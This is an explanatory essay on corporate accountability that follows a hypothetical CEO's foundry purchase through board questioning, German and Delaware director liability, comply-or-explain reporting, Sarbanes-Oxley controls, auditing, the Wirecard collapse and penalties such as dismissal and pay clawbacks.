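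Suppose the pump company's directors review the foundry purchase a year later. It saved 22 million euros in the first year, compared with the 40 million a year promised in the May paper. A director asks the CEO why the company had to buy in May. She answers that a competitor was about to bid, and the company could have ended up depending on a rival for its pump housings. He asks who told her this and what she did to check it. She says a banker mentioned it over lunch and she had no time to check.

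The directors then talk without her. They decide that owning a foundry was a reasonable idea, but that she had presented a rumour as fact. They reduce her bonus and tell her to state the source of any information about a rival bidder in future papers.

Her first answer added almost nothing to the May paper. The directors learned about the lunch only because one of them asked a second question, and Bovens considers the chance to ask an essential part of accountability. He doesn't think openness is enough, because a company can publish its reasons without anyone in particular having to examine them. The actor must also be obliged to answer, since a CEO who could choose when to explain herself might do so only after good years.

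Scholars disagree about whether the forum must be able to do anything about a bad answer. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks accountability differs from merely passing on information because consequences are possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. By his definition, consequences can be informal, such as public embarrassment, can include rewards, and can be imposed by someone other than the forum.

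### What led to it and why it was right

An explanation describes what led to a decision, whereas a justification argues that the decision was right. If the CEO says she bought the foundry because a banker told her that a rival was about to bid, she is explaining the purchase. If she says that casting the company's own housings will save 40 million euros a year, she is justifying it. Either can be true without the other. The savings could be real even if she bought the foundry because bigger companies pay their chiefs more, and she could have paid too much even if the rumour was her honest reason.

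The directors can check the CEO's justification for buying the foundry without knowing her motives, because costs and alternatives are facts about the business. They need her explanation mainly because she will bring them more proposals. If she bought the foundry for the savings, she will presumably lose interest in acquisitions that don't offer any, but if she wanted a bigger company, she will propose another acquisition and again present attractive figures.

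People who are asked why they did something often give a justification instead of explaining what led them to do it, and the justification is usually easier to defend. A director who wants the explanation may do better to ask about events, such as when the CEO first thought of buying a foundry and whom she talked to that week.

### The burden of proof in Germany

A plaintiff normally has to prove the whole case, but when a company sues an executive, Section 93(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act moves part of this burden to her. According to Fleischer's *Liability of Managing Directors under German Stock Corporation Law*, the company has to prove only that it lost money because of something she did or failed to do. She must then prove that she acted with the care of a prudent businessperson. In the law journal editorial *Die Rolle des Aufsichtsrats beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*,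 Strohn (2018) regards this reversal as a visible result of executives' duty to answer to the supervisory board.

Suppose the pump company is German and the foundry turns out to have been worth only 250 million euros. The company would have to show that the CEO bought it and that the purchase caused the loss of 150 million. To avoid liability under Germany's business judgment rule, she would have to show that she could reasonably believe she had adequate information and was acting for the company's good. Under section 93(4), the supervisory board's approval in May would not remove her liability. She therefore has a strong reason to investigate before she buys and to keep the records.

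Fleischer describes two large investments that went wrong. Deutsche Telekom paid more than 8 billion euros for a mobile phone licence at an auction in 2000. Germany's highest civil court found no breach of duty, because management had prepared the decision well and the technology looked promising. All of Deutsche Telekom's competitors had taken part in the auction, and banks had been willing to lend it the money. BayernLB, a Bavarian state-owned bank, lost more than 4 billion euros on an Austrian lender. It sued its former managers, alleging that they had bought the lender without proper due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes of its target. Fleischer writes that buying a company without this investigation is generally a breach of duty.

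An executive can also defend herself by saying she relied on an expert. The expert must have been independent, qualified and aware of all the relevant facts, and the executive must have checked that the advice was plausible. The bank that valued the foundry might not count as independent because of its fee.

This law is much better at producing justifications than explanations, because a CEO can keep a perfect file whatever her motive was.

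### Where the 55 dollars came from

The directors of Trans Union, a Delaware company that made most of its money leasing railway wagons, approved its sale after a twenty-minute talk. They lost the court case that followed, largely because they had not asked enough questions. In September 1980 the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had asked the company's controller whether a buyer could pay 55 dollars a share, mostly with borrowed money, and repay the loans from Trans Union's own cash within five years. The calculation estimated what a buyer could afford, not what the company was worth.

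Van Gorkom took the price to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Five days later, Pritzker was having the merger papers drafted and wanted the board's decision by that Sunday evening.

Most of the directors came to the Saturday meeting without knowing its purpose. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the 55-dollar price himself, or how he had arrived at it. They had no documents to study, and Van Gorkom hadn't read the merger agreement either. The finance chief told them that 55 dollars was at the low end of the fair price range. They approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at an opera event he was hosting.

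The directors argued that the price was 17 dollars above the market price of 38, and that they knew the company well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Supreme Court of Delaware held that they had been grossly negligent and were liable. The court reasoned that a premium over the share price means little to a board that doesn't know what the company is worth. The directors had a duty to make "reasonable inquiry" of Van Gorkom and the finance chief, which would have shown them how little basis the price had. Nobody had accused them of dishonesty, so the court treated their motives as irrelevant.

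The decision remains controversial. The lower court had sided with the directors, and holders of almost 70 per cent of the shares had voted for the sale. A three-month search for other buyers had produced no better deal, although the agreement with Pritzker made one harder to reach. Directors who did the same today would often not have to pay, because Delaware soon introduced its exemption for carelessness. But boards had learned to obtain an outside valuation before selling a company. A valuation improves the record, but it doesn't replace asking who first suggested the price.

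### Comply or explain

Shareholders also want explanations, but they can't sit down with a CEO and ask for them. In Britain, companies give them written explanations under a system called "comply or explain". It was proposed by a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former head of his family's chocolate company, which reported in 1992 after several companies with healthy-looking accounts had suddenly collapsed. The committee wrote a code of good practice and proposed that listed companies either follow it or give their reasons for not doing so. The London Stock Exchange made it a condition of listing that companies state whether they had followed the code and explain any departures from it.

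Cadbury's committee preferred "comply or explain" to a law because companies differ. For example, a rule that the chair must leave after nine years may be sensible for most companies but harmful for one whose CEO has just resigned. Under comply or explain, that company can keep its chair and tell its shareholders why, and they decide whether the reason is good enough.

Suppose the pump company's chair is in her tenth year. The company could write that the board "considers the current arrangement to be in the best interests of shareholders". Any company could publish this sentence about any departure, and nothing that happened later could prove it false. Or the company could write that she will stay until next March to oversee the integration of the foundry, and shareholders could check then whether she had left. It could add that another director is leading the search for her successor and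 will review her performance in the meantime.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied the statements of 245 British companies outside the financial sector between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told shareholders very little. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than all the others, including those that followed it mechanically. Well-run companies may be better at explaining themselves, so this doesn't prove that the departures helped, but it does suggest that investors are wrong to treat every departure as a bad sign.

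Many companies seem to claim full compliance with the code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, thinks investors and their advisers have become suspicious of departures from it. The FRC (2026) warned in March that companies therefore claim to comply even when another arrangement would suit them better, and produce boilerplate that reveals little about how they are governed.

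The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that 39 of the 100 companies in the regulator's latest annual review departed from at least one provision of the code, compared with 25 the year before. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, puts the 2024 figure at 28. The companies are a random sample, so the rise of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The code had also changed in the meantime. More companies are probably using the freedom to depart, but the increase could be small.

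Nearly all the companies named the provisions they had departed from. The best also explained why their alternative was appropriate, whether it was temporary, what risks it carried and what they were doing about those risks. But the regulator said the quality of explanations was inconsistent and needed to improve. The year before, the FRC (2025) had said explanations were becoming clearer and more specific.

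By Bovens's standard, "comply or explain" is fairly weak accountability. The company must give reasons, but it addresses them to thousands of shareholders, most of whom will never reply. A large investor can ask the chair a follow-up question in private or vote against her, but a small one has little reason to look into the explanation.

### When having to explain improves judgement

An explanation informs other people, but having to give one might also improve the decision, if a CEO who knows she will have to explain herself thinks harder beforehand. Psychologists have run many experiments to test this, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effect depends heavily on how and when people have to justify themselves.

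People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its opinion, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they have already committed themselves, they spend their effort on defending what they did. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that

- has views they don't know;
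- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reach a judgement more than about a particular result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The CEO's May meeting with her board satisfies only some of these conditions. The directors have a legitimate reason to ask and presumably want an accurate answer. But she has known them for years and can guess what they like to hear, and they know less about foundries than she does. Above all, she made up her mind between March and May, so she already has a position to defend when they question her.

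It would be easy for directors to tell an executive at the start of the year that any large proposal must come with an account of how she reached it, and to keep their own opinions to themselves until she has spoken. It is hard to say how much this would help, because most of the relevant experiments used students who had nothing at stake and would never again meet the people they had to explain themselves to.

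Boards also have to choose whether to judge the CEO's reasoning or her results. For a long time, experiments supported judging the reasoning. In one by Simonson and Staw (1992), students played managers who had backed a product that then sold badly, and had to decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision spent less than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. If the same applies to CEOs, one who is judged only on the foundry's profits may keep investing in it to prove that she was right.

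A much longer experiment had a different result. Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to four groups. One group answered for the accuracy of its forecasts, one for the quality of its reasoning, one for both, and one for neither.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. All three accountable groups forecast better than the group that wasn't held accountable. People judged on accuracy forecast better than people judged on reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But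 people judged on reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to others, and readers of those explanations made better forecasts. Judging people on both gave some of each benefit.

A board has less evidence for judging its CEO than the organisers of a forecasting tournament have for judging forecasters, because forecasters answer many questions with clear outcomes and a CEO may buy only one foundry. Suppose good CEOs succeed in 60 per cent of their acquisitions and poor ones in 40 per cent, and the directors think theirs is equally likely to be either. After one success, the probability that she is good rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. Because directors learn so little from the result, they have to give more weight to her reasoning. They should still look at the results, since otherwise she could keep her job by writing good explanations of bad decisions.

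### People who do not know their own reasons

Strohn asks what a right to ask questions is worth if no answer exists. He had self-learning AI systems in mind, but psychologists have raised a similar doubt about people.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and practically everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

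Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to what caused their judgements. They work out a plausible cause much as an onlooker would, but it feels to them like remembering. When they are right, an onlooker would often have been right too.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall, Sikström and Olsson showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

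Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no clear difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and real choices.

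If the CEO's account of the foundry purchase is like this, watching her for signs of lying would not help, because she would believe her own account. "A rival was about to bid" is the sort of reason a sensible executive would have for hurrying, so she might find it as convincing as the directors do, even if she was moved by the thought of running a bigger company.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to her. Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and nobody can have a good reason for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings. A CEO who spends two months on a purchase compares prices, reads contracts and argues with her finance team, and she can remember doing these things. But people can also be fooled about matters they care about. When Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about moral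 issues, 69 per cent of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

Better questions seem to help. Petitmengin, Remillieux, Cahour and Carter-Thomas (2013) repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, they detected the swap 80 per cent of the time. This is a reason for directors to question the CEO soon after a decision, and to ask what happened at each step, not just why she made it.

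### Checking an explanation against something else

The directors don't have to take the CEO's word for her reasons, because an explanation usually implies other facts that they can check. If the rumour at the March lunch led her to buy the foundry, the finance team should have started valuing it after the lunch. If a file shows that the team started in January, her account is wrong or at least incomplete. If she was in a hurry because of the rival, she would probably have pressed the seller about who else was interested, perhaps by email.

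An explanation also leads the directors to expect certain behaviour later. Suppose another supplier comes up for sale, with no sign of a rival bidder. A CEO who bought the foundry only because she feared losing it should be in no hurry this time. If she again asks the board to decide within days, the directors have some evidence that the rumour was not her main reason the first time, whether she was lying or mistaken about her own motives.

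These checks cannot always reveal a CEO's motive, because one who wants both the savings and the bigger salary may behave exactly like one who wants only the savings. She can also read the files before she answers and make her account fit them. Her explanation is therefore more informative if she gives it before she knows what the directors will compare it with, and if other people wrote the records.

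At the May meeting, the directors could have asked her to write down why the company should buy now, how she knew, and what result would show she had been wrong. That might take a page, and they could reread it a year later. The May paper gave a reason, "advanced interest from a competitor", but no name, date or source, so the directors had almost nothing to check.

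## Public disclosure, certification and outside audit

The pump company's directors couldn't tell whether a rival had wanted the foundry, but the rival's managers and the foundry's former owners knew. If the CEO announced that she had beaten a competitor to the purchase, either group could contradict her.

Public disclosure adds overseers who know things the directors don't, or who have more time to look. Investors can sell their shares or vote against the directors. A bank may be able to demand repayment if the company's debts grow too large relative to its profits. Regulators can investigate, and journalists can call former employees. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have more reason than most shareholders to search for bad news. The CEO can't dismiss any of these overseers, but most have to start from what her company publishes.

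### What the public would learn about the foundry

Suppose the company is listed in New York and has assets of 3 billion euros. It signs the contract on 1 June and takes over the foundry on 1 September. American listed companies publish an annual report, three quarterly reports, and a notice within four business days of certain major events. Quarterly reports are due 40 days after the quarter ends, or 45 for smaller companies, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

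| When | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| March to May | Nothing |
| Early June | A notice with the seller, the price and the main terms |
| By 9 August | A quarterly report that mentions the purchase and how the company will pay for it |
| Early September | A notice that the company now owns the foundry |
| By 1 March | The annual report, with audited accounts that divide the 400 million among land, machines and goodwill (whatever the company paid beyond the value of the assets it can identify) |

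The notices cover the terms of the deal, and the company can say as little as it likes about why it wanted the foundry. The public gets closest to the CEO's own explanation in the periodic reports, where managers must discuss their results and any known trends or uncertainties likely to affect them. No rule requires managers to publish their forecast that the foundry would save 40 million euros in its first year. If it saves 22 million instead, they have to decide whether investors would care about the shortfall.

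The lunch, the two rejected alternatives and one director's view that the price was too high would all stay private. The public would learn more if the foundry were also a listed company. Under American rules, it would then have to describe its contacts with other bidders, usually under names like "Party A", in the document asking shareholders to approve the sale. Anyone who doubted the rumour could check it against that description.

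### What executives and boards must sign

Since 2002, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the CEO and the finance chief to sign a personal certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that:

- they have read the report, and as far as they know it contains nothing materially false or misleading;
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for a system that brings important information to them, and have evaluated how well it works;
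- they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls.

A CEO can still say that she didn't know about a false figure, but that defence is awkward now that she has certified that the company has a system for telling her. Many chief executives protect themselves by asking their subordinates to sign similar statements. The foundry's manager might sign one for the head of manufacturing every quarter. Signing could prompt the manager to mention a problem, or he could get used to signing without reading.

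Section 404 covers the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the section's two parts. Under section 404(a), managers of every public company must assess these controls each year, and can't call them effective if they have found a material weakness. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must also examine the controls and give an opinion, but many smaller and recently listed companies are exempt.

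The missing pressure tests at the foundry would probably fall outside section 404, because they concern the safety of the housings and not the accounts. The auditor might not look at the foundry's financial controls in the first year either, because companies may leave a business they have just bought out of the assessment. Accounting Today reports research finding that companies that did this were more likely to misstate their accounts in the year after the purchase.

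Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code asks the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the financial year, and to describe any that were not and what it is doing about them. These include operational and compliance controls as well as controls over the accounts, so the rule on pressure tests could well count. But the board decides which controls are material, no auditor has to check the declaration, and, as with the rest of the code, a company that doesn't comply can explain why instead. The provision applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose financial year ends in December will publish their first declarations in early 2027.

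### What an outside auditor tests

The outside auditor is an accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. To check the purchase, its staff would read the contract, trace the 400 million euros out of the company's bank account and confirm that the company owned the land. They would also count some of the foundry's stock and ask a sample of customers how much they owed. Auditors normally ask banks directly for the company's balances, because a manager could forge a bank statement.

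Auditors look for material misstatements, not every error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which would be 15 million euros for a company earning 300 million. They could easily miss a false invoice for 2 million. Amounts below the threshold can still be material, for instance if they turn a loss into a profit.

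The auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which means a high level of confidence but no guarantee. Auditing textbooks express the remaining risk as a product:

risk of a wrong opinion = risk that the accounts are materially wrong × risk that the auditor's tests miss it.

Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent risk of giving a wrong opinion. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the accounts are wrong before she tests them, she can use tests that would miss one such misstatement in five. If she puts the chance at 50 per cent, her tests must miss no more than one in ten, so she needs more evidence. Auditors therefore test less when managers seem honest and well organised, which helps dishonest managers who give that impression.

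She has to consider whether the foundry is still worth its value in the accounts, though, like the internal auditors, she doesn't judge whether the company should have bought it. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay 400 million for permanent annual savings of 40 million, but only 220 million for savings of 22 million. The company might have to write down the difference. Managers can reply that the savings will grow, and they can usually test the foundry's goodwill together with the rest of its division. If the pump business is worth far more than its value in the accounts, the surplus offsets the foundry's shortfall and hides it, just as the company average hid the foundry's reject rate.

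The company pays for all this. In the United States, the audit committee hires the auditor and agrees on the fee, and in Britain and Germany shareholders normally appoint the firm that the board proposes. Either way, an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose a client. Arthur Andersen earned 52 million dollars from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Sarbanes-Oxley later banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Investors could in theory pay instead, but few would, for the same reason they leave monitoring to the board.

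### What section 404 achieved and cost

Companies with less than 75 million dollars of publicly held shares have generally never needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. Companies just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be similar, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of the auditor's work. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors made this comparison for companies with 25 to 125 million dollars of publicly held shares from 2004 to 2015, and summarised the results on CLS Blue Sky Blog.

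They estimated that section 404(b) raised audit fees by 50 per cent and overheads by 25 per cent. Costs fell in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly their earlier level after regulators pressed auditors to do more. They found no evidence that accounts became more reliable, judging by either later corrections or profits that the business didn't seem to explain.

A 25 per cent rise in overheads seems too large to come from testing controls alone, and may partly reflect other differences between the companies. In a sample from 2019 to 2023, GAO found a smaller effect on audit fees, which typically rose by 13 per cent, or 219,000 dollars, when a company lost its exemption. The sample was too small to represent companies in general.

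*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) is more favourable to the auditors. It estimates that exempt companies saved 388 million dollars in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But according to a law-firm blog's report of the study (freewritings.law, 2018), about 9.3 per cent of the exempt companies that called their controls effective were probably wrong, and an auditor's opinion would have cut this to 5.8 per cent. Because these companies didn't fix their controls, they lost an estimated 719 million dollars in operating performance. Their share prices also took longer to fall, which the study counts as a further cost of 935 million dollars.

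That last figure is mostly a transfer, since people who sold the overpriced shares gained what the buyers lost. The 388 million also excludes any savings in the companies' staff time. The exemption may therefore have cost only a little more than it saved, or no more.

Both studies concern small companies, but in May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting much larger ones. Only companies with at least 2 billion dollars of publicly held shares would need the auditor's opinion, and only after five years on the market. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, about 81 per cent of reporting companies would be exempt, including many that already are. These companies account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

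An earlier extension of the exemption seems to have done little harm. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with revenues below $100 million, and McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found no evidence that these companies' controls or accounts got worse. But a company with $1.9 billion of publicly held shares may be quite different from those low-revenue companies.

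### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich that processed card payments for online shops, received clean audit opinions for about a decade before it collapsed. It said that in countries where it had no licence, mostly in Asia, partner companies handled the payments and owed it commission. The partners supposedly left this money in accounts run by a trustee, so it never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. By 2018 this business accounted for most of Wirecard's reported profit.

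Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In January 2019 he and Stefania Palma used a whistleblower's documents to report that staff in Singapore were suspected of forging contracts. Reporters visited the addresses of Wirecard's partners in the Philippines and found a family living at one address. That October the newspaper published internal files listing the customers of a partner in Dubai, and several of those customers said they had never heard of the partner.

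Wirecard denied everything, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, suspected that the critics were manipulating the share price. In February 2019, BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. In April, it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum and Palma, and the outside auditor, EY, approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts. Prosecutors dropped the complaint in 2020.

In October 2019 the supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partners' business from 2016 to 2018 was real, because documents were missing and the partners would not cooperate. It also lacked adequate evidence for about 1 billion euros in the trustee's accounts. Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts.

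EY was now auditing the 2019 accounts and had papers that placed the money in two Philippine banks. The banks said the papers were forgeries. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could find no adequate evidence of 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of the company's total assets. The chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned the next day. On 22 June the company said the money probably didn't exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, fled abroad. Braun went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges.

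EY said that even a very thorough audit may miss a fraud in which several parties collude. But the *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balances. It had relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

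KPMG had no better access to the partners than EY did, but it had a different task. The supervisory board had asked it to test specific accusations made by the journalists and report on each one, so when evidence was missing, that became a published finding.

Besides changing the audit committee's right to question department heads, the German reform of July 2021 requires listed companies to have an audit committee, with one expert in accounting and another in auditing, and to change their audit firm after ten years at most. Auditors of listed companies face liability of up to 16 million euros for ordinary negligence, four times the old limit, and unlimited liability for gross negligence. The job of checking suspicious accounts passed from a private panel with few powers to BaFin, which can now search premises and seize documents.

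The ten-year limit would probably have made little difference at Wirecard. EY had been the auditor since 2009, so a new firm's first audit would have been of the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to approve anyway. The reform also requires listed companies to have effective controls, but unlike American auditors under section 404(b), their auditors don't have to publish an opinion on those controls.

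### When better reports tempt executives to distort them

Better reporting might itself encourage distortion. Hermalin and Weisbach argue this in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (working paper 2008, *Journal of Finance* 2012), using a model in which investors try to judge a CEO's ability.

The investors start by assuming that she is average, which the model scores as 0. Write *τ* for how sure they are of this and *q* for how precise the company's report is. After reading the report, they estimate her ability as

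*q* / (*q* + *τ*) × the reported result.

A CEO gains more from inflating a report when investors trust it more. If *τ* and *q* are both 1, investors give the report half the weight, so inflating the result by 10 points raises their estimate by 5. If the report becomes more precise and *q* rises to 4, they give it four-fifths of the weight, and the same inflation raises their estimate by 8.

Investors in the model expect the executive to inflate her reported result, so they mark it down. She has to inflate it anyway, because they would mark down an honest report too. This can waste money. For example, she might offer customers secret rebates to bring their orders forward, which improves this quarter's figures but reduces later profits.

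More precise reports also make the executive's job less secure, so shareholders have to pay her more to take it. A penalty for distorting the figures can raise her pay further if it is too weak to stop her, because shareholders must then compensate her for the risk of punishment as well as the trouble of distorting them. A penalty is likely to help only if it is severe enough.

Hermalin and Weisbach argue that shareholders could not fully avoid the problem by keeping precise information inside the boardroom, because outsiders would still learn something from how the board acted on it. They would see, for example, if the CEO lost her job. Insuring her against bad news would also be risky, because she would earn more the worse she did.

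A better reply to their argument is that disclosure rules usually come with other rules. The model separates the precision of reports from the controls that deter distortion, and Hermalin and Weisbach count the certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley among those controls. The act strengthened both. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that section 404 led companies to report more conservative earnings, the opposite of what more exaggeration would produce. He also found that the section imposed a cost on small companies by lowering their market value.

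In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, shareholders benefit from better information, but at some point the extra costs may exceed the benefit. This isn't a recommendation of secrecy. In a summary of the article, Hermalin and Weisbach (2011) add that they largely ignored cases where executives and shareholders both want better information. The theory alone can't be used to determine whether any real company has passed the point where costs exceed benefits.

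### Reporting twice a year

The worry that managers chase quarterly figures is also an old argument for reporting less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish one half-year report in place of three quarterly ones, a choice they would make each year by ticking a box on the annual report. *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (Brady, Breheny et al., 2026) describes this as potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. Like the proposal on auditors' opinions, it had not become law by late November.

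Several investor and adviser groups object to the proposal, and some, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, warn that it would widen gaps in what investors know, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. Four accounting professors argue that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms (*How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, Knowledge at Wharton, 2026).

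Britain began requiring companies to publish quarterly updates in 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found that the requirement had no significant effect on how much companies invested. Fewer than one in ten companies had stopped publishing quarterly updates by the end of 2015. This suggests that quarterly reports do less harm than their critics fear, and that many American companies might keep them if investors asked.

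If the pump company did switch, its notices about the foundry purchase would come out as quickly as before, but its regular results would take longer. When a problem begins in January, investors now see its effects by about 10 May. With a half-year report and the same 40-day deadline, they would wait until 9 August, unless the problem was serious enough to need its own notice.

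## Consequences for executives, and how often misconduct is found

Reports, audits and explanations deter an executive only if she thinks she may be caught and would lose something as a result. If the pump company's CEO had invented the rival bidder, she could lose her job, part of her pay, her savings, her freedom and her reputation. Different people decide each penalty, and the penalties are often milder than they look.

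| Consequence | Who triggers it | What blunts it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The board | Severance pay, or a "resignation" on agreed terms |
| Recovery of pay | The company, under stock exchange rules or its own contracts | Narrow rules on which pay counts |
| Civil liability | The company, its shareholders or a regulator | Insurance and settlements |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors | The need to prove intent, and companies that never report the crime |
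| Loss of reputation | Future employers, investors and the press | Confidential settlements |

### Dismissal

Boards seldom openly dismiss a chief executive. Lucian Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, put the rate at about 2 per cent a year in large American companies. He modelled a board that gradually learns how able its CEO is, and found that a dismissal would have to seem to cost at least 200 million dollars for boards to act so rarely. Taylor thought most of this reflected directors' reluctance to remove a CEO, not a real cost to shareholders.

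The 2 per cent figure excludes CEOs whom the board pushed out quietly. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, therefore ignored what companies said about each departure and compared how often CEOs left after good and bad results. They estimated that between 38 and 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Boards evidently remove more weak CEOs than they admit. But directors can see poor results, so this is weak evidence of how they treat a CEO who delivers good results and misleads them.

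A dismissed CEO may also leave with a large severance payment. Under American contracts, she usually loses severance only if the board dismisses her for "cause", which generally means serious misconduct. A board that can't prove misconduct, or doesn't want to argue about it in public, may prefer to pay. In Germany, the supervisory board needs an important reason, such as a gross breach of duty, to remove a manager before her term ends. The German governance code recommends limiting her severance to two years' pay.

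McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. The board treated this as a dismissal without cause, so he kept a large package of cash and shares. The following July an employee reported another relationship. The company searched its servers and found evidence of three, in emails that Easterbrook had deleted only from his phone. McDonald's sued him, and in December 2021 he returned cash and shares then worth more than $105 million, which the company presumably would not have recovered without the employee's report.

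### Recovery of pay

Since late 2023, Rule 10D-1 has required companies listed in the United States to have a policy for recovering bonuses that were based on wrong accounts. When a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus money its current and former executives received over the previous three financial years above what they would have earned under the corrected figures. Nobody has to show that an executive did anything wrong, and the company may not insure or reimburse executives for the money they return. Under the older provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, only the SEC could demand repayment, only from the CEO and the finance chief, and only after misconduct.

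Suppose the pump company pays its CEO a bonus of 1 per cent of pre-tax profit. It reports a profit of 300 million euros and pays her 3 million, then discovers that a clerk's error overstated the profit by 60 million. The correct bonus was 2.4 million, so she owes the company 600,000, including the part she has already paid in tax.

The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so she would keep her salary and a bonus for completing the foundry purchase. If she bought the foundry on a false pretext but the accounts recorded the purchase correctly, she would lose no pay under the rule. The rule also gives executives a reason to argue that an error is too small to need correcting.

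Boards can write broader terms into their own contracts and pay plans. After the sales scandal at Wells Fargo became public, its board cancelled or took back more than $130 million of John Stumpf's and Carrie Tolstedt's pay.

### When a company must sue its own executive

A board that sues its CEO may have to explain in court why it approved her proposal. This gives directors a reason to drop the matter, and German law is meant to stop them from doing so.

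The leading case, *ARAG/Garmenbeck* (1997), concerned ARAG, an insurer that had lost money through its dealings with a London company called Garmenbeck. Its supervisory board voted not to sue the head of the management board, and two of its members challenged the vote in court. The Bundesgerichtshof held that a supervisory board in this position must:

1. establish what happened and whether the executive breached his duty;
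2. estimate the company's chances of winning and of actually collecting the money;
3. normally pursue the claim if those chances are good.

The board may still decline if important company interests weigh at least as heavily as the reasons for suing. A trial might damage the company's reputation, for example, or paralyse its management. Sympathy for the executive can count only in exceptional cases. The court left executives wide discretion over business decisions but gave the supervisory board much less over whether to enforce the company's rights. Board members who let a good claim lapse can be liable themselves.

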